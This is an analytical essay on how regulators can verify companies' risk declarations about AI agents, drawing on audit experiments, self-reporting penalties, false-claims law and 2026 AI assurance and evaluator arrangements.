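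Under ARC, one top score is enough for the top tier, so proof that the agent can issue refunds by itself would settle the last step. Careful auditors can more easily disagree about scores such as "blast radius". It would help if somebody who hasn't seen the retailer's answers completed the new form. The regulator could then correct the tier whenever the two forms differ, but penalise the retailer only where a record contradicts what it wrote.

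If each audit took two people two weeks, 50 audits a year would need about five full-time inspectors. Most governments could afford that. Checking every high-risk agent every year would take far more people, which is why many schemes use private auditors.

### When clients choose their auditors

A private auditor usually works for the company it examines. If it writes a harsh report, the client can hire someone else next year, and other companies may hear about it. An auditor known for leniency can attract business. It can also charge less, because a favourable report agreed in advance requires little testing.

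This conflict of interest is widespread. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write that the audited party hires the auditor directly in every market they know of. They cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

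Reputation can also encourage auditors to be honest, because a certificate from an auditor known to approve everyone is worth little to a customer. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in the corrupt market they studied. But this helps only if the people reading the report care whether it is true. If the retailer needs an audit only to satisfy a rule, it can buy the cheapest favourable report.

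### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an independent environmental audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

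The scheme required auditors to have technical degrees and renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

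In 2009, the researchers and the regulator randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in and around two cities to a new system. The other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
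| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The repeat measurements, called backchecks, usually took place within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors.

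Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, compared with 59% in the backchecks. They reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, when only 19% were in that range. Auditors who invented readings probably chose this range because such readings looked more plausible than very low ones. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard.

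The new system reduced these false passes by 80%, but auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit (39%, against 14% in the backchecks). Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The reduction was clear for water pollution but too small to distinguish from zero for air pollution.

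Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is because plants slightly over a limit seldom faced a closure notice or lost their electricity, while those more than ten times over it usually did. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The study of extra inspections ran in Gujarat at the same time, so better information seems to have achieved something there that more visits did not.

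### Why the parts can't be separated

The experiment tested the whole package against the old system, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. Nobody knows how much of the 80% came from random assignment and how much from the backchecks, the central pool or the bonus.

The parts also depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would keep attracting clients despite some risk of a backcheck. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and invent the readings as before. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old fee, they would have too little money to do the work.

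There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the backchecks. When the bonus began in the second year, auditors in the new system immediately reported pollution 0.26 standard deviations higher, with no similar jump under the old system. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately if another of their clients had recently had a backcheck, perhaps because they realised that someone was now checking their work. Neither comparison was randomised, so other explanations remain possible.

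About three plants in ten didn't file an audit in a given year, and the new system didn't change that. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. The state government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### Assigned auditors for AI agents

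A similar system for agents needn't be expensive. Suppose each of the 100 high-risk deployers needs a $20,000 audit. They could pay into a pool, which the regulator could use to pay auditors it assigns by lottery. Repeating one audit in five would cost another $400,000, or $4,000 per deployer. If companies were buying such audits for $3,000 on the open market, the regulator could reasonably suspect that nobody was doing the tests.

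Agents are in one way easier to recheck than factories, because a second auditor can test the same frozen copy of an agent, while a plant's emissions may change in the ten days between two visits. But the agent may respond differently each time, and honest auditors may disagree on questions that require judgement. An auditor's pay should therefore depend on its average error over many audits, measured mainly on facts that a second auditor can reliably establish, such as the agent's permissions.

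A yearly lottery might also waste time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to learn a client's business, which would suit a bank with dozens of connected agents better than the retailer.

### AI assurance in 2026

The company AIUC offers a voluntary certification for AI agents called AIUC-1. In 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, announced that they would pair it with SOC 2, a widely used examination of how service companies protect data. The joint offering includes technical tests of the agent, which assessors repeat every quarter, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*.

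For a product that changes often, quarterly tests are much better than an annual form, though a change made the day after a test could go unexamined for almost three months. The certificate also covers only what the assessor examined, so a certificate for the agent that answers customers' questions doesn't cover the agent that sends them payments.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the US civil liberties group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the main sources of risk and "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's hiring law as an example, because the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

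Better scope wouldn't solve the technical problems. In a companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it says assessors still struggle to design tests that measure what they are supposed to measure, and that it is hard to predict how people will use an AI system. Most questions about an agent also lack the agreed method and agreed limit that existed for testing a water sample from a Gujarat textile plant.

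An outside auditor also needs enough access to discover what the client left out. Some of the most extensive arrangements are with companies that build frontier models, not with those that deploy them. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving staff of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Evaluators with such access can watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, so they depend much less on the company's own description.

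The same access can make evaluators dependent in other ways. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, proposes ways to limit this. Under its conditions, AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, no payment should depend on the findings, and evaluators should have full editorial control over what they publish.

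These conditions would prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but they wouldn't stop an AI company from switching evaluators after a critical report. Random assignment addressed that problem in Gujarat, but for now there may be too few qualified evaluators for a lottery to be practical.

Large consultancies may have a conflict of interest as outside auditors. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would also evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture's main business includes helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it has useful knowledge of how deployers behave, but a firm that earns money from adoption may be reluctant to report that a leading model is unsafe. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded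 evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

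- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It doesn't apply to a retailer that only deploys an agent, although a good audit of the underlying model would give the retailer better information for its own form.

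*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the two dates is also odd, because an auditor could start work a month before its client has decided what the controls should achieve.

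Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. She welcomes the accord but argues that it has a large gap, since it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a rigorous assessor with broad access, another could hire the firm that designed its controls and limit the review to a few of them, and both could say they had kept their promise.

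Schellman would benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work, especially if they favoured firms that already hold accreditation, but the criticism is still fair. The accord's value depends heavily on what "independent" means, and a company that chooses its own auditor can define the word to suit itself.

Desai's remedies are less convincing than her diagnosis. She asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality oversight. Gujarat's old system already had qualifications, certification and a standard report format, yet nearly three in ten of its readings were false passes. A review of the auditor's paperwork would not have caught made-up readings, so quality oversight could achieve more if it meant having someone else repeat a random share of the tests, as the engineering colleges did.

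## Liability, penalties and credit for honest reports

An audit that exposes a false description deters other deployers only if the deployer that gave the description loses something. The law can make that deployer pay for the harm its agent causes or for the false statement itself, and can reduce the amount if the deployer reports its own mistake.

### Liability for harm and for false statements

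In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt could easily prove what the chatbot had told him because he had a screenshot.

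Other harms are much harder to trace. If the refund agent leaks a customer's address and a fraudster uses it months later, the customer may not know which company leaked it. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that only 26% of 300 business leaders surveyed by the security vendor Arkose Labs were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The law firm Ashurst describes a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is split between the companies that supply the model, build the system and deploy it.

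Suppose a control costs the retailer $100,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 million loss to customers from 2% to 0.5%. It prevents $150,000 of harm a year on average, so a retailer that had to pay for all the harm would buy it. If victims could trace only half of the losses, the control would save the retailer $75,000, less than the control costs. If the retailer were worth only $2 million, it could pay no more than that toward a $10 million loss, so the control would save it at most $30,000.

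A penalty for false statements can work in both situations. An auditor can compare the form with the agent's settings before anyone gets hurt, and the penalty can be small enough for the retailer to pay. If the retailer falsely claims to have the control, a $1 million penalty with a 20% chance of detection costs it $200,000 a year on average, twice the cost of the control.

But this penalty applies only to lies. A retailer that truthfully reports having no spending cap does not incur it, however dangerous its agent is, so some other rule has to require the cap.

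### What a confession should cost

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much a regulator should charge those who admit breaking a rule. If p is the chance of an inspection and s is the penalty for an unreported violation, the charge for confessing should be

r = p × s

Suppose a regulator inspects 20% of 1,000 deployers each year, at $20,000 per inspection, and the penalty for an unreported violation is $900,000. The expected penalty is $180,000, so a deployer that cares only about money breaks the rule if it gains more than that by doing so. Suppose 100 deployers break the rule.

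| | No credit for confessing | Confessing costs $180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers that break the rule | 100 | 100 |
| Average payment by each | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Deployers that may face an inspection | 1,000 | 900 |
| Inspections | 200 | 180 |
| Cost of inspections | $4 million | $3.6 million |

Breaking the rule costs the same on average in both columns, so the same deployers break it. The regulator saves $400,000 because it doesn't have to inspect those that confess. Deployers that dislike risk also benefit, because they can pay $180,000 for certain instead of facing a one-in-five chance of losing $900,000.

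In this model, every deployer that breaks the rule confesses, so the 180 inspections never find a violation. If the inspections were cancelled, deployers could stay silent without risk, and the confessions would stop. A finance ministry that looked only at the number of violations found might wrongly conclude that the inspections were a waste of money.

The charge has to reflect how good the inspectors are. If they miss half of the violations they examine, the charge should fall to $90,000. Kaplow and Shavell also consider the cost of processing confessions and collecting payments. With the numbers above, the regulator saves money only if that cost is less than $5,000 per case.

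The saving also depends on how the regulator finds violations. Police at the roadside have to watch every car, so a driver who admits speeding doesn't reduce their work. Similarly, a confession wouldn't reduce the checking done by software that reviews every payment an agent makes. A confession saves much more when the regulator knows about a harm but not who caused it. If 30 companies' agents could have leaked a list of addresses, one company's confession could end the investigation of the other 29.

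### Why deployers may still keep quiet

Kaplow and Shavell suggest that people may not confess in practice because the discount is too small, because they don't know they have broken a rule, or because they know their own chance of getting caught is unusually low. A deployer with a 2% chance of detection faces an expected penalty of only $18,000, so it won't pay $180,000 to confess.

In the model, someone who confesses keeps the benefit of the violation. With AI agents, a regulator would presumably make the retailer adopt the missing controls, so confessing would also cost it the $180,000 a year it was saving. Credit for honesty is therefore likely to work better for mistakes the retailer wants to fix anyway, such as a permission nobody meant to grant, than for violations that are still profitable.

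Reports can help even if some deployers still lie. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) analyses schemes that aren't flexible enough to make everyone truthful. It finds that allowing reports and punishing the lies that inspectors detect still leads to better conduct than having no reports.

### The EPA Audit Policy

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has allowed the agency to reduce or waive the penalty for a company that finds a violation, reports it promptly (now normally within 21 days), corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

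Waiving the whole penalty is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's formula. If confessing carried no penalty, a company could break a rule, profit from it and then confess. The EPA limits this by excluding repeat violations from the waiver and keeping the right to recover the money a company saved by not complying.

*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) examines what happened after companies reported their own violations. Nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003. Toffel and Short matched 688 of them with facilities that hadn't reported themselves but were in the same industry and had the same record of air-pollution inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years.

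Facilities that reported their own violations had 21% fewer inspections in later years than these matched facilities. The reduction was 27% for facilities with no recent violations, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of a reduction for facilities with a poor record. EPA had not promised anyone fewer inspections.

Later inspections of the facilities that confessed were also more than twice as likely to find no violations. This must mean twice the odds, because about 85% of all inspections were already clean. Doubling the odds would raise 85% to about 92%, a worthwhile improvement.

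The facilities may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient towards companies that seemed cooperative. A later version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, makes leniency a less likely explanation. Toffel and Short found that facilities committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, a measure that doesn't depend on an inspector's goodwill in the same way. The evidence was strong only among facilities with good past records. The article published in 2011 again concluded that the companies studied had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

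None of these studies randomly assigned companies to confess. A company might confess because it has just hired a better environmental manager, who would have reduced violations anyway. Many confessions also concerned minor matters, such as missing reports. The policy therefore seems to have helped EPA recognise some well-run companies, but its record is weak evidence that a discount would persuade a deployer to reveal a dangerous agent.

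Fear of getting caught also played a part. Toffel and Short had found earlier that facilities were more likely to confess after a recent inspection or prosecution. A regulator that offered credit but cut its inspections might receive few confessions.

### The False Claims Act

The MORSECORP and LOGZONE settlements arose under the False Claims Act, a US law that dates from the Civil War. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that answers benefit queries for a federal agency, and its contract requires a person to approve every decision. The company certifies that this happens, but the agent decides by itself. A case under the Act could then proceed in four steps.

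1. **A false claim.** The company sends an invoice while misrepresenting its compliance. The falsehood must be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government knowingly pays despite a breach, this is strong evidence that the breach isn't material.
2. **Knowledge.** The government must show that the company knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. It doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud.
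3. **Damages.** The company owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, which in 2025 ranged from $14,308 to $28,619.
4. **The whistleblower's share.** A private person can start the case in the government's name and typically receives 15% to 25% of the money if the government takes over, or 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

If the company sent 24 monthly invoices of $10,000 and a court treated the full $240,000 as the loss, it would owe $720,000 in damages and at least $343,392 in penalties. It could argue for a smaller loss because the agent did answer the queries.

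The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that knowledge depends on what the company actually believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. A deployer that slants an answer therefore can't escape liability just because its lawyers later find a defensible reading of the question, which is a common defence. The government still has to prove what the company believed, and internal emails may be the best evidence.

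Whistleblowers can supply that evidence. A clerk knows whether the staff read refund requests or approve them at a glance, but few inspectors could tell from a form. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, rewarding whistleblowers raises p, the probability of detection, without hiring more inspectors.

A company can be liable for a false security claim even if nobody has suffered a breach. In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws while claiming that they met cybersecurity standards. The Department of Justice maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. Illumina didn't admit liability.

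The department reached nine cybersecurity settlements, worth about $52 million in total, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. That was less than 1% of the more than $6.8 billion it recovered under the act that year. Its cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2026 included one for about $421,000 with the machining company Swiss Automation, announced in December 2025, and the one with LOGZONE in June.

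The act's credit for confession is small. A court may reduce triple damages to double if a company reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it, before any case begins, and cooperates fully. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, that discount would make confessing financially worthwhile only if the company's chance of getting caught were at least two in three. In settlements, the Department of Justice can accept less than double damages, but normally not less than the government's full loss. At that minimum, confessing would make financial sense if the chance were at least one in three.

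A larger limitation is that the act protects only government money. It covers a company that bills a federal agency or avoids paying one, but not a clothing retailer that sells to the public. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a separate federal crime, but that law doesn't offer whistleblowers a share.

### Companies that exaggerated their AI

US regulators have punished several companies for false statements about AI, usually because the companies claimed that it could do more than it did.

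| Company | Claim | What regulators alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments | It hadn't developed that ability | $225,000 penalty, 2024 |
| DoNotPay, a legal service | It offered a "robot lawyer" | It hadn't tested whether the product matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment, final in 2025 |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology firm | Its voice system removed the need for people to take orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | No penalty, partly because of its finances, 2025 |
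| Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI firm | Its product made less than one severe error per 100,000 outputs | The figure was probably inaccurate | Settlement with the Texas attorney general without a fine, 2024 |

Presto exaggerated its system's autonomy to investors, whereas a deployer filling in a risk form has a reason to understate its own system's autonomy. A regulator could detect some misleading statements with little effort by comparing what a company tells each audience. If the retailer tells investors that its refunds are "fully automated" and tells the regulator that a clerk approves each one, at least one statement is misleading.

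The Pieces case is closer to understatement, because the company allegedly made its product look safer than it was. The settlement required the company to disclose how it had calculated its error rates. These cases show that existing laws against deception can be used against false claims about AI. But two of the four companies paid nothing, and the other two paid little more than the $180,000 the retailer could save in one year by understating.

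### A false answer to an insurer

Insurers also base their terms on customers' answers. In 2022, International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. Its chief executive signed a statement saying that the company used multi-factor authentication for remote access and other purposes. The policy began in April, and hackers attacked the company with ransomware in May. Travelers investigated and concluded that the authentication protected only the firewall.

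In July, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy from the beginning. The manufacturer agreed in August, so the court never decided whether the answer was false. The cancellation left the manufacturer without cover for the attack it had just suffered.

An insurer could ask the retailer whether a clerk approves every refund above $200. If the retailer lost its cover because the answer was false, the penalty would be severe and would grow with the size of the loss. In Illinois, an insurer may be able to cancel the policy even after an honest mistake, if the error materially affected the risk. This gives applicants a reason to check their answers before signing.

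But insurance is a poor substitute for inspection, because an insurer may not investigate an answer until somebody makes a claim. Cancelling the policy can also hurt outsiders. If the retailer's agent reveals thousands of addresses and the retailer can't pay, its customers may depend on the insurance money.

Since 2016, UK law has been more lenient toward businesses that carelessly give insurers wrong answers. If an insurer charged £10,000 but would have charged £20,000 had it known the truth, it can generally halve its payment. It can still refuse to pay anything if the falsehood was deliberate or reckless. A similar rule for AI agents would leave some money for victims while still penalizing careless answers.

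### Signing in person

Fines on a company may not deter the manager who fills in its forms, so some laws require a named person to vouch for them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of US-listed companies to certify the companies' accounts. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully up to 20.

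Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies manipulated accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but used real business decisions more, such as offering discounts to bring sales forward, to reach the profits they wanted. The act changed many things at once and followed famous scandals, so certification may not have caused either change.

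Share prices give mixed evidence on whether investors learn anything from sworn certification. In 2002, US regulators ordered executives at 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the market barely reacted. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that the share prices of the banks involved rose. Outsiders find banks' assets hard to judge, which might explain why investors learned more from certification by banks. If so, certification could also be useful for AI agents that outsiders find hard to judge. However, share prices can't show whether the accounts became more accurate.

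Proving what an executive knew is hard. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to face charges under the certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. An executive who signs a form about an AI agent could even more plausibly say that they didn't understand the agent. It might help to have the engineer sign for the agent's permissions and the head of refunds sign for the clerks' reviews.

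For several years, having people sign a form before filling it in seemed a much easier way to make signatures work. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people who did this answered more honestly. In its largest experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed afterwards, which could raise their premiums.

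The same researchers and two colleagues published six more experiments in 2020 and found no such effect. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. The data had about the same number of drivers at every mileage up to 50,000 and none above it, but in a real sample few people would drive as far as 49,000 miles in a year. The journal retracted the original paper that year. Moving the signature box on an AI risk form is therefore unlikely to improve the answers.

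### What applies to agents now

On 30 October 2026, the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They cover competition, financial services, data protection and communications. The statement explains how existing laws apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use them. In a joint letter in November, the DRCF (2026) told ministers what the regulators expect from firms that bring these agents to market.

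Personal agents act for consumers, for example by finding and buying a coat. The retailer's refund agent acts for a business, so guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is more relevant to it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

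One of the guidance's examples is an agent that handles refunds. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect customers' legal rights and the shop's terms. If the agent keeps ignoring an extended returns policy, the shop should quickly correct its instructions or process.

Consumer law has no risk tiers, so the retailer can't reduce its duties by describing its agent as less autonomous. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund for a faulty coat, the retailer is responsible, whatever it attested about the agent. But the regulator still has to find out about the refusal, and a customer who believes the agent may never complain.

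Financial services depend more on firms' own classification. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that some agents may need the regulator's authorisation at launch and others may need it later as they change. Firms have to identify which of their agents' activities require it. A mistake can be serious, because carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a crime in the UK. For authorised firms, *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that the regulator has said responsibility stays with the business and its senior managers. The regulator can fine or ban senior managers personally.

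Under the EU's AI Act, a company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a retailer with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €200,000. Giving false information might save the retailer close to that amount in a single year, so the fine would deter it only if detection were almost certain.

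EU countries also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that explicitly cover software. Courts will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume that a defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes the link too difficult to prove. This will make some harms easier to trace to a cause. However, the rules mainly concern manufacturers, and they cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not an unpaid refund.

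### Penalties that discourage looking

Heavy penalties for knowing falsehoods can give deployers a reason not to learn the truth. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 25% chance that its agent can send refunds without approval. A test would cost $10,000. If the test found the problem, the retailer would have to spend $180,000 on controls or knowingly lie and face a 20% chance of a $1 million penalty. It would buy the controls, because the expected penalty is $200,000. Testing would therefore cost the retailer $55,000 on average, while not testing would cost it nothing if the law punishes only knowing falsehoods.

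The False Claims Act partly answers this objection by treating deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. But a retailer that never considered the possibility may be only careless, which the act doesn't punish. Punishing every false answer would cover careless retailers, but the penalty would have to be at least $1.1 million to make testing worthwhile in this example, and honest retailers that made a mistake would have to pay it too.

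A more practical rule would require the test itself. If every deployer had to submit its test results, the regulator could easily see which results were missing. A $100,000 fine for a missing result would then be nearly certain and would exceed the $55,000 cost of testing. The rule would have to specify the test, so that the retailer couldn't choose one its agent was sure to pass. The stricter US rule on lead pollution may have worked similarly, by making plants track something that some had never measured carefully.

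The regulator also has to avoid penalising those who look hardest for errors. Suppose one shop reviews 1,000 of its agent's refunds and reports eight errors, while another reviews 50 and reports none. The first shop's error rate is probably close to 0.8%, but the second shop's could plausibly be as high as 6%. Ranking the shops by reported errors would put the second shop first. The regulator could remove most of that advantage by asking how many refunds each shop reviewed and giving no credit for a clean result from a tiny sample.
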